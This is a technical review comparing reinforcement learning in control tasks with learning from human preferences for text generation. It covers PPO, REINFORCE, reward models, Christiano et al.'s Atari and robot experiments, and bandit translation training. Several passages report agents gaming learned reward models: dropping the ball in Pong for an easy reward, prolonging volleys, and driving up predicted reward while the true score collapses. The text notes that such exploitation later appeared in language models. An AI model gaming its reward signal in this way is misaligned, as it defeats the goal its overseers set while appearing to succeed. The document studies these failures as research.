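# From control tasks to text generation: which reinforcement-learning assumptions hold when models learn from human preferences

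## The two settings and the eight assumptions at issue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the scoring rule a programmer would write with one learned from people's judgments. This is useful because people can recognise many kinds of good behaviour that they cannot write down as a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, whose goal is hard to express as a number to maximise.

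Kaufmann and colleagues trace reinforcement learning from human feedback to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, still used the older name when they scaled the idea up to neural networks that played Atari games and moved simulated robots. Developers of language models then adopted the method, and it became a central step in turning a text predictor into a chatbot. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), finds the method's roots in economics, philosophy and optimal control. The method took its algorithms from control, along with assumptions about what a learning problem looks like.

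### A walking robot and a written answer

Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot whose task is to walk forward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used this task and six other robotics tasks to compare versions of the algorithm that language-model developers later adopted. The part that learns is the policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the policy is a neural network. At every step it receives 17 numbers for the positions and velocities of the body. According to the Farama Foundation's *MO-Walker2D* page, it outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the joints. A physics engine then computes where the body goes next, and the cycle repeats.

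Each step also produces a reward. In the version documented in Gym, OpenAI's toolkit of such tasks, the reward is a bonus for staying up plus a term for forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort (0.001 times the sum of the squared actions). One run of the task, called an episode, lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the walker's height or torso tilt leaves a set range. Every episode starts from almost the same upright posture, with a little random noise in each number.

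In text generation, a language model receives a prompt, such as a question about why the sky is blue. It produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, one at a time until it produces a special token that marks the end. A reward model, a network trained on human comparisons, then scores the finished answer. After each token, the new situation is the old text with that token added, and no physics engine is involved.

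Text generation can be described as a control task in two ways. The token-level view treats each token as an action, while the response-level view treats the whole answer as one action.

| | Walking robot | Text, token-level view | Text, response-level view |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and velocities of the body | The prompt and the tokens so far | The prompt |
| Action | Six joint torques | The next token | The complete response |
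| Transition | The physics engine computes the next posture | The token joins the end of the text | None |
| Reward | A number at every step | The reward model's score, at the last token | The reward model's score |
| Episode | One run, until a fall or the step limit | One response, until the end token | One prompt and one response |
| Horizon (steps per episode) | Up to 1,000 | The number of tokens in the response | 1 |

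### Return, value and the policy gradient

In control, two things together decide what happens in an episode: the policy and the environment dynamics, meaning the rules by which an action changes the situation. Write $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ for the probability that the environment then moves to $s_{t+1}$. The probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is the probability of its starting state times all of these factors:

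$$p_\pi(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The agent tries to maximise the expected return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Schulman and colleagues used 0.99. With that value, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%.

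Suppose the walker falls at step 400. The fatal torque may have come at step 399 or at step 370, and most of the steps before that were probably fine. Working out which actions deserve the credit or the blame for a result is the problem of credit assignment, and much of the machinery of reinforcement learning exists to deal with it. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the return that the policy can expect from there on. A critic is a second network that learns to predict this value. The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out, or is expected to turn out, than the average action in the same state, and a critic makes it possible to estimate this after a single step:

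$$A(s_t,a_t)\approx r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

If the critic predicted a return of 50 before a step, the step earned a reward of 1, and the critic predicts only 40 from the new posture, then the estimated advantage is 1 + 0.99 × 40 − 50, or −9.4. The walker's stumble makes the estimate negative long before the walker falls.

The simplest algorithm that learns from such numbers is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. In the notation that Lambert uses, with $\theta$ for the parameters of the policy and $J$ for its expected return, REINFORCE follows the gradient

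$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\bigl(G_t-b(s_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. The factor in front of it sets how far to move them, and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The environment dynamics do not appear in the formula. Taking the logarithm of the trajectory probability turns the product into a sum, and the dynamics terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. The algorithm can therefore improve a walker without a model of its mechanics, provided it can run the walker and observe the results.

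The term $b(s_t)$ is a baseline, a number subtracted from the return to make the gradient estimate less noisy. Suppose three answers to a prompt score 8, 9 and 10. Without a baseline, the update for each answer raises its probability, and only the small differences between the updates show which answer is better. With a baseline of 9, the best answer becomes more likely and the worst less likely. The subtraction does not bias the gradient as long as the baseline does not depend on the action taken. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own actions is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a baseline that is the same for every action. The baseline can be as simple as a running average of rewards or as elaborate as a critic.

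Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of Schulman and colleagues, adds a critic and a limit on each update. It saves data by taking several gradient steps on each batch of experience, but after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio $\rho_t$, the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Without a limit, this correction can lead to what Schulman and colleagues call "destructively large policy updates". PPO therefore maximises the smaller of $\rho_t A_t$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t$, where clipping means cutting the ratio off at the ends of the interval. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the objective does not increase further once a good action's probability has risen by a fifth or a bad action's has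 fallen by a fifth. If an update has moved an action's probability in the wrong direction, the limit does not apply, so the gradient can reverse the change. To estimate the advantages, PPO blends observed rewards with the critic's predictions in proportions set by $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the estimate rests on the rewards that followed, and lower values rely more on the critic.

Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on their seven robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no clipping or other restraint, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because one robot did very badly. Their alternative to clipping, a penalty on the KL divergence (a statistical distance) between successive policies, scored between 0.62 and 0.74. Language-model training also uses a different KL penalty, based on the distance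 from the reference model, which is the language model before reinforcement learning.

### From comparisons to scores

All of this needs a reward, and people who compare two pieces of behaviour do not supply one. They say which they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such choices into scores by assuming that the probability of preferring one item is a logistic function of the difference in scores. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt $x$, with scores $u_1=r(x,y_1)$ and $u_2=r(x,y_2)$,

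$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(u_1-u_2)=\frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1}+e^{u_2}},$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of being the preferred response, and a lead of two points 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a gap in points likewise predicts how often one player beats the other.

A reward model is a network that computes $r$. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe its training as ordinary binary classification, in which the network learns to give the preferred response in each labelled pair the higher score. The loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-))$, where $y_+$ is the response the rater chose. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding 100 to every score for a prompt would change no prediction, so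 the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

In the control version, the items are clips of behaviour rather than responses, and a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps. Christiano and colleagues fitted a network that scores single steps, although raters judged only whole clips. The network's step scores must therefore add up to totals that explain the raters' choices between clips.

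### One action or many, in symbols

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set out the token-level view as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$,

$$s_t=(x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),\qquad a_t=y_t,\qquad s_{t+1}=s_t\mid a_t,$$

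where the bar in the last equation stands for joining the token to the end of the text. The starting states are prompts drawn from a dataset. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the usual reward is zero at every token except the last, which receives $r(x,y)$.

The response-level view is a contextual bandit, a problem with one decision and no aftermath. The name comes from slot machines: the player sees some context, pulls one arm and collects. Here the prompt is the context and each possible response is an arm. The objective, again without the KL penalty, is to maximise

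$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of prompts. This formula has no discount factor and no sum over steps.

The same network serves both views, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

REINFORCE gives exactly the same gradient in the token-level and response-level views if the only reward comes at the end, nothing is discounted and the baseline depends on the prompt alone. The updates differ once the algorithm uses quantities that exist in only one view. In the token-level view, a half-finished answer is a state, so a critic can assign it a value and different tokens can receive different advantages. The response-level view has no such intermediate states, so every token shares the advantage of the whole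 response. Practitioners have often mixed the two views. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the classical recipe learns its reward model as if for a bandit and then runs PPO token by token, which they call a contradiction.

A table in Lambert's textbook compares standard reinforcement learning with RLHF for language models, mostly at the response level. In RLHF, the policy starts from a pretrained language model instead of random parameters. A learned reward model replaces the environment's reward, which gives the designer more control and more to build. The completion does not determine the next prompt, so there are typically no state transitions. The action is a whole completion, and the reward usually covers all of it with no discounting. The horizon is often a single step, though Lambert allows that a conversation of several turns, each a message from the model followed by a reply,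 can have a longer one.

### Eight assumptions from control

Some of the assumptions carried over from control are part of the mathematics above. Others come from the algorithms or from how Christiano and colleagues collected their comparisons.

1. Each step earns its own reward, and these rewards add up. The walker receives a number for speed and effort at every step, so a good stride scores well at once, whatever follows. Christiano and colleagues extended the idea to human judgment by treating a preference between two clips as a comparison of two sums.

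2. The environment responds by rules that the agent does not know and that may be random. The walker's policy contains no equations of motion. It can discover what a torque does in a given posture only by applying it.

3. Later reward counts for less. Schulman and colleagues used the same discount factor, 0.99, for robots and for Atari games. Discounting balances near rewards against distant ones, and in tasks that never end it keeps the total finite. Christiano and colleagues did leave it out when they modelled the raters' choices, which amounts to assuming that a rater does not care when in a clip something happens.

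4. Learning starts from near-random behaviour. The first clips that Christiano and colleagues put up for comparison came from an untrained policy. A robot in that position has to hit on the beginnings of a gait by accident before training can reinforce them.

5. Gradients are so noisy that learning needs a critic and tightly limited updates. As Ahmadian and colleagues explain, a critic reduces the noise at the price of bias, because its predictions can be wrong. Control researchers generally accepted that price, along with the cost of training a second network.

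6. The highest return is the whole goal, and variety has no value in itself. If one gait earns more than all others, a policy that never uses another has lost nothing. Randomness is useful as a means of finding better actions. PPO has an optional bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy is, and Schulman and colleagues justify it by the need for exploration. They used a small one on Atari and none in their comparison on the seven robots.

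7. The clips that people compare start in different situations and have a fixed length, so the agent does not choose when to stop. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the simulator to a chosen state. One robot might already be upright at the start of its clip while the other was on the floor, which makes a preference harder to interpret. They also removed episodes of variable length, because an episode that ends when the robot falls gives away part of the task. On the robots, a penalty that the agent had to learn about replaced the early ending.

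8. Fresh human comparisons arrive during training. Christiano and colleagues ran the policy, the collection of judgments and the fitting of the reward model side by side, so that raters kept seeing what the latest policy did. They asked less often as training went on: after twice as many steps, about half as many questions per unit of time. Kaufmann and colleagues treat this kind of interactive feedback as central enough to make it a criterion for inclusion in their survey.

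## Learning from comparisons in games and simulated robots, 2017–2018

An agent needs thousands of hours of experience to play an Atari game well, and nobody can score that much play by hand. Christiano and colleagues asked people about less than 1% of what their agents did and trained a reward model to score the rest. Their method is still in use. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) fitted reward models for simulated robots with the same formula, which adds up the rewards for individual steps.

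### One training run, step by step

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains it on the reward model's predictions.
2. Pairs of clips from that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, go to a rater.
3. The reward model trains on the rater's answers, and its new version goes back to the first process.

The rater can pick either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and "can't tell" pairs are excluded from the data. Most raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, and they took three to five seconds per answer on average. Their instructions for the walker were to compare movement to the right first and use height as the tiebreaker.

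Let $\hat R(c)=\sum_t\hat r(o_t,a_t)$ be the reward model's total for a clip $c$, where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$. People sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is much better than the other. The model therefore assumes that one answer in ten is random:

$$P(c^1\succ c^2)=0.9\,\sigma\bigl(\hat R(c^1)-\hat R(c^2)\bigr)+0.05.$$

The predicted probability never rises above 95%, so a single careless answer cannot force a large change in the rewards. This allowance for mistakes was about the right size, since *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to the 2017 work, found mistakes in 5% to 10% of its raters' answers.

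The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The algorithm normalises their outputs and averages them. To choose which pairs to show the rater, it draws ten times as many as it needs and keeps those on which the three predictions vary most. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards, so the algorithm also shifts the final predictions to an average of zero and scales them to a fixed spread.

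Each update of the reward model changes what the policy should maximise. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because they expected them to cope with a changing reward. For the games they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which combines a policy gradient with a critic. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. They kept the usual settings for both, except for TRPO's entropy bonus, which they adjusted to keep the policy exploring as the reward changed.

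### Results with 700 and 5,500 comparisons

To measure success, Christiano and colleagues took tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the agent. They compared training on the true reward with training on human choices between two clips and on synthetic choices, made by a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

The first test used eight robotics tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Raters cannot see torques in a video, so the researchers removed the effort penalty from the rewards. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, though learning was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The human results come from one run per task, and an author supplied the answers on two tasks, so small differences between the learning curves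 mean little.

Seven Atari games were harder. Raters made 5,500 comparisons per game, and a black area covered the score on the screen. With synthetic answers, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It got near that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic answers. On Qbert, the agent with human feedback never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) says more bluntly that on games like Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all".

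The method is most useful where no reward exists. Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, landing upright each time, with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience meanwhile. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg, and with about 1,300, an agent in the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, and the evidence for these behaviours is video rather than a score.

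### Why a learned reward can beat the true one

On the simulated robots, training with 1,400 synthetic comparisons gave slightly better results than training with the true reward, even though the true reward determined the answer to every comparison. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped. A shaped reward gives credit for intermediate steps, so the agent has some guidance before it reaches the goal.

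Learning a reward from clips can shape it as a side effect. Suppose a clip shows ten frames of a paddle moving into position and then a winning shot worth one point. A network that assigns 1 to the shot and a network that assigns 0.1 to each of the ten frames before it give the clip the same total, so a comparison involving this clip supports both equally. The second network rewards the agent earlier and leaves less credit assignment to the critic. Christiano and colleagues describe the learned reward as positive for behaviour that high reward typically follows. OpenAI's recordings of Breakout and Pong also show the predicted reward coming before the actual one.

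Human raters can shape the reward by favouring behaviour that helps an agent learn the task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers worked clearly better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer a robot that stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it helped less. In Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car. Raters gave credit for any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed the one trained on the game's score.

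Ibarz and colleagues found that the same habit can do harm. Their raters favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, and the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour as a result. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart. Even with synthetic answers, predicted and true rewards agreed better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and agents could exploit this imprecise timing in some games. The learned step rewards were therefore useful guidance but not reliable measurements of each step.

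### Clips, single frames and scores

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic answers. In the simulated robot tasks, replacing clips with single steps sharply reduced performance for the same number of comparisons. Longer clips were generally more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Human raters needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips, the rating time grew roughly linearly with length. The researchers chose the shortest clip length at which this linear relationship held.

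Later theory explains part of this trade-off. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, study a rater who gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of $m$ equal segments of an episode, instead of comparing two clips. The reward lost during learning then contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

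where $H$ is the number of steps and $r_{\max}$ the largest possible reward per step. If $H\,r_{\max}=20$, a single verdict on the whole episode gives a factor of about 22,000, and ten segments give 2.7. The total for a long segment can lie so far from zero that the verdict is almost certain in advance and carries little information. If the rater reports the total itself, the number of segments hardly matters. The result fits the finding that short clips yield more per frame, but the theory leaves out the time a person needs to grasp what is going on. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, propose letting raters adjust the length as they work.

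Another ablation gave the reward model the true total reward for each clip instead of a comparison. This worked much worse on the robots, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much. In Atari, where the researchers reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. Comparisons lose information about the size of rewards. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100.

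Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement helped less than one might expect, and on some tasks it made results worse. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because it did no better than random selection and slowed training. Adikari and colleagues also selected pairs at random, after finding that an uncertainty-based sampler gave only a modest gain.

### Episode endings and starting states

Christiano and colleagues removed early endings, which could have taught a robot to stay up even with a useless reward model. If the model gave every posture a small positive reward, a robot that stayed up longer would collect more, whatever the raters preferred. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analysed this effect in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations. Rewards that are always positive encourage the agent to survive, and rewards that are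 always negative encourage it to finish early. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tested for the effect with two tiny tasks. Two implementations of a popular imitation method matched the expert when the goal was to survive but did worse than random when the goal was to stop.

In Atari games, Christiano and colleagues sent the agent no signal when it lost a life or the game ended. Ibarz and colleagues kept this design. As a side effect, their agent never learned to surface in Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player has to come up for air. The penalty for ending a game was small, and staying underwater left more time to shoot enemies.

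Another problem was choosing the states from which clips should start. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had shown their expert, a program, two short runs from the same state. This requires a simulator that can start from any state and a supply of sensible starting states. For a robot with dozens of degrees of freedom, most randomly chosen states are unreachable, and a robot behaving well would visit only a small fraction of the rest. Christiano and colleagues therefore used clips that started from states the policy had reached. They told raters to ignore how the agent got into its situation, and to treat a clip that begins after the agent has died as average play. Text generation avoids this problem because a language model can produce any number of responses to the same prompt.

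### Starting from demonstrations

Freire and colleagues explain that an agent that starts out acting at random, as the 2017 agents did, can get stuck. When it reaches a good state that no rater has seen, the predicted reward there is arbitrary and probably lower than in some mediocre state that raters have already approved. The policy learns to avoid the good state, so raters never see it. On a task that required ten correct choices in a row, the 2017 method did worse than methods that learn from demonstrations. It improved when the policy that produced the clips took a random action 10% of the time.

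Ibarz and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate an expert game tester, who had recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games, before any rater saw it play. Training then continued with up to 6,800 comparisons. In some runs the algorithm also generated its own comparisons, always ranking a clip of the expert above a clip of the early agent. Instead of a policy-gradient method, they used deep Q-learning from demonstrations, which learns a value for each action and usually picks the action with the highest value.

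In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games with very sparse rewards, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. With demonstrations and the automatic comparisons, it scored about 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with the expert's 33,000. In Qbert, the agent did better with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and a single demonstrated episode often provided much of the benefit. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven games and the human expert in two, Pong and Enduro. In Enduro, however, the demonstrations made the agent worse because the expert played that game poorly.

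Ibarz and colleagues also ran their optimiser without demonstrations and compared its scores with those from 2017. Their agent scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the earlier agent had scored 0 with synthetic answers, but only 3,000 in BeamRider, where the earlier agent had scored 10,000. Comparisons could train two very different kinds of algorithm, although scores in individual games depended heavily on which algorithm was used.

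### When the comparisons stop

In the most consequential ablation, the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning of training. As the policy improved, it reached situations unlike those in the early clips, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model has to extrapolate to situations on which it has had no feedback, and that training can push the policy toward situations whose reward the model overestimates.

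Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. This brought no significant improvement in any game, although a finished model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the results were much worse, as the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. In these experiments, lasting reward exploitation, which later also appeared in language models, occurred only when the reward model was frozen. When raters kept comparing new clips during training, they could mark an exploit down once it appeared regularly.

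In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) investigated why a learned reward model can fail to train new agents. Using synthetic comparisons in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, they kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the agent trained between them. Longer training improved the original agent, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model did worse. The researchers suspect that the comparisons had become concentrated on good running, with few examples of the clumsy movements every new agent starts with. They did not see the same trend in small grid worlds, so the explanation may not be general. In one grid world, averaging five reward networks eliminated the failures, so ensembles are useful for more than choosing which comparisons to request.

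### The eight assumptions in this work

| Assumption | How the 2017–2018 work used it | Did the work test it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Step rewards add up | Basis of the reward model | In part: clips against single steps |
| 2. Unknown environment dynamics | Agents learned by running the simulator | No |
| 3. Later reward counts for less | Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.995 for the policy, none within clips | No |
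| 4. Near-random start | All agents in 2017 | Yes: comparisons alone failed in two of nine games |
| 5. Critic and limited updates | A critic in 2017, with limited updates on the robots | Not separately |
| 6. Return is the whole goal | Entropy bonus only as an aid to exploration | No |
| 7. Fixed-length clips with different starts | All comparisons | No |
| 8. Fresh comparisons | Standard procedure in both years | Yes: early-only comparisons and frozen reward models did badly |

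The experiments tested the first assumption less well than their number suggests, because most runs used synthetic answers from a program designed to compare sums of step rewards. Those runs show that an algorithm can recover a usable reward from such comparisons, but not that people judge clips by adding up step rewards. *SP3O* (2026) cites evidence that people also consider how promising a clip's final state is.

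## From bandit translation to token-by-token PPO, 2015–2022

Machine translation researchers applied policy gradients to text before Christiano and colleagues published their work on Atari and robots. The translation systems were small recurrent networks, and most of their rewards came from a formula instead of a person. But Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, finds no marked algorithmic difference between training an interactive translation system and refining a large language model with RLHF. In both cases the system produces a complete text, receives a numerical score for it and adjusts its probabilities.

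### Training on the finished sentence

A translation network normally learns to predict each word of a human translation from the words before it. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) identified two problems with this. During training the network always continues a human translator's text, but in use it continues its own, so its mistakes can accumulate. The training loss also covers one word at a time, while researchers judge the finished sentence, usually with BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences the sentence shares with a human translation. Ranzato and colleagues therefore treated the network as a policy, each word as an action and the finished sentence's BLEU score as the reward. They could train on this reward with REINFORCE, which needs only the reward's value, not its derivative.

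REINFORCE alone never converged within a reasonable time. A vocabulary of $W$ words allows $W^T$ sentences of length $T$, and $W$ is typically 10,000 or more. An untrained translation model produces random lists of words, and almost none of them score well enough to indicate how to improve, whereas an untrained robot gets slightly different rewards for slightly different failed movements.

Ranzato and colleagues' remedy, MIXER, first trains the network in the ordinary way. They described the benefit in terms of perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words at each step. A good model on one of their datasets had a perplexity of 50, against about 10,000 for a random one. Over a 20-word sentence, that cuts the number of likely outputs from about $10^{80}$ to about $10^{34}$. MIXER then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and keeps the ordinary loss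 for the rest. It moves the boundary towards the beginning in stages until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence.

On German-to-English translation, MIXER raised BLEU from 17.7 to 20.7. For news headlines, it raised ROUGE, a similar overlap score for summaries, from 13.0 to 16.2. The gains were specific to the metric used in training. The headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the ordinary network's 8.2.

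### Why REINFORCE is noisy on text

A pretrained start made REINFORCE usable, but its gradient estimates were still very noisy. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, explained where the noise comes from. Let $Q(s_t,a)$ be the return that the policy can expect if it chooses word $a$ in state $s_t$ and then carries on as usual. The exact gradient takes account of every word in the vocabulary at every position:

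$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a}Q(s_t,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\right].$$

REINFORCE estimates the sum over all words from the one word the policy sampled, and estimates $Q$ from the reward that followed. If the policy chooses the third word well but the tenth badly, the third word can lose probability too. Longer sentences introduce more of these errors into each estimate.

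Bahdanau and colleagues trained a critic to predict $Q$ for every word in the vocabulary at every position. Their critic had an advantage that a robot's critic lacks, because it could read the correct translation during training. They also gave it a reward at every step. BLEU can be computed for half a sentence, so each word earned the change in score that it caused:

$$r_t=R(y_1,\dots,y_t)-R(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

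If the first three words bring the score to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in turn, their rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1. The rewards for all the words add up to the score of the complete sentence, as the control setting assumes, but only because a formula can score incomplete sentences.

The large vocabulary also caused trouble for the critic. The critic sometimes assigned very high values to words that the policy almost never chose, because it had hardly any experience with those words to correct its estimates. Bahdanau and colleagues had to add a penalty that pulled all the critic's predictions towards their average. They also computed its training targets with a slowly updated copy of the critic, because training did not work without one.

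The results did not settle whether the critic was worth this effort. On a German–English dataset of 153,000 sentence pairs, ordinary training reached a BLEU of 19.3, REINFORCE with a simple baseline 20.9, and the actor-critic method 21.7. The best result, 22.2, came from REINFORCE with the critic's predictions as its baseline. On an English–French dataset of more than 12 million pairs, the actor-critic method came out ahead, 30.9 to 29.8. These scores are for picking the most likely word at each step, and a wider search narrowed the differences. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that noise had helped on the small dataset by preventing the network from memorising it. They concluded that researchers can often reduce the variance of REINFORCE enough to make it practical. After 2023, others used that point to argue against PPO.

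### A single rating and no correct answer

Both of these systems learned from sentences that already had a human translation. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) addressed the case where a user rates one translation and the system never sees a correct one. It used the older statistical translation systems, and *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) extended the idea to neural networks. The system receives a sentence, samples one translation, gets one score for it and updates. The 2017 paper describes the earlier linear version as reinforcement learning in a decision process with a single state, which is the response-level view.

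A program simulated the ratings in these experiments by comparing each translation with a hidden reference. The experiments started from a network trained on European Parliament proceedings and adapted it to news commentary and to TED talks. BLEU rose by up to 4.1 points on the news commentary and 5.9 on the talks. About one point of this gain came from using the running average of past scores as a baseline.

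Kreutzer and colleagues also tried comparisons between two translations of the same sentence. They made a plausible but worse alternative by drawing a single word from a reversed ranking of the vocabulary, because drawing every word that way produced gibberish. Learning from these pairs was 10 to 100 times faster, but it gained at most 1.8 points on the news and nothing significant on the talks. Networks adapted with single ratings lost only about two points on parliamentary text, compared with more than four after ordinary training on correct translations from the new domain.

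People give coarser and less consistent ratings than a formula does. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, built these faults into their simulation. They estimated that a system with a vocabulary of 50,000 could produce about $10^{94}$ different 20-token sentences, of which it gets to test only one. They first tried the critic of Bahdanau and colleagues but could not get reasonable results. That critic needed the correct translation and a reward for each word, and a user's rating provides neither.

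Nguyen and colleagues switched to A2C, the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari. Its critic predicts one value for the sentence so far, instead of one for each possible next word, so rare words distort it less and it has far fewer parameters to learn. Users rated the whole translation, as in a bandit problem, but the algorithm treated every word as an action and estimated a value for each unfinished sentence. Later work used PPO to train large language models with the same combination of whole-output ratings and word-by-word actions.

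After a single pass through the data, average sentence-level BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 2.8 points for German to English and 1.1 for Chinese to English. Adding as much random variation as real human ratings showed reduced the gains by about 30%. Even when the simulated user could only answer 0 or 1, the system improved by at least a point. Harsh or generous raters made little difference unless they were extremely harsh.

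Ratings also improved networks that started well short of full training, which complicates the idea that policy gradients need a strong start. Networks with only one pass of ordinary training gained 7.1 and 3.6 points from ratings, much more than fully trained ones, but more than 95% of the rated sentences had also appeared in ordinary training. On unseen text, the weak networks gained only 1.6 and 0.9 points in corpus-level BLEU. Another pass of ordinary training on the same sentences, using correct translations instead of ratings, gave them 3.9 and 2.3.

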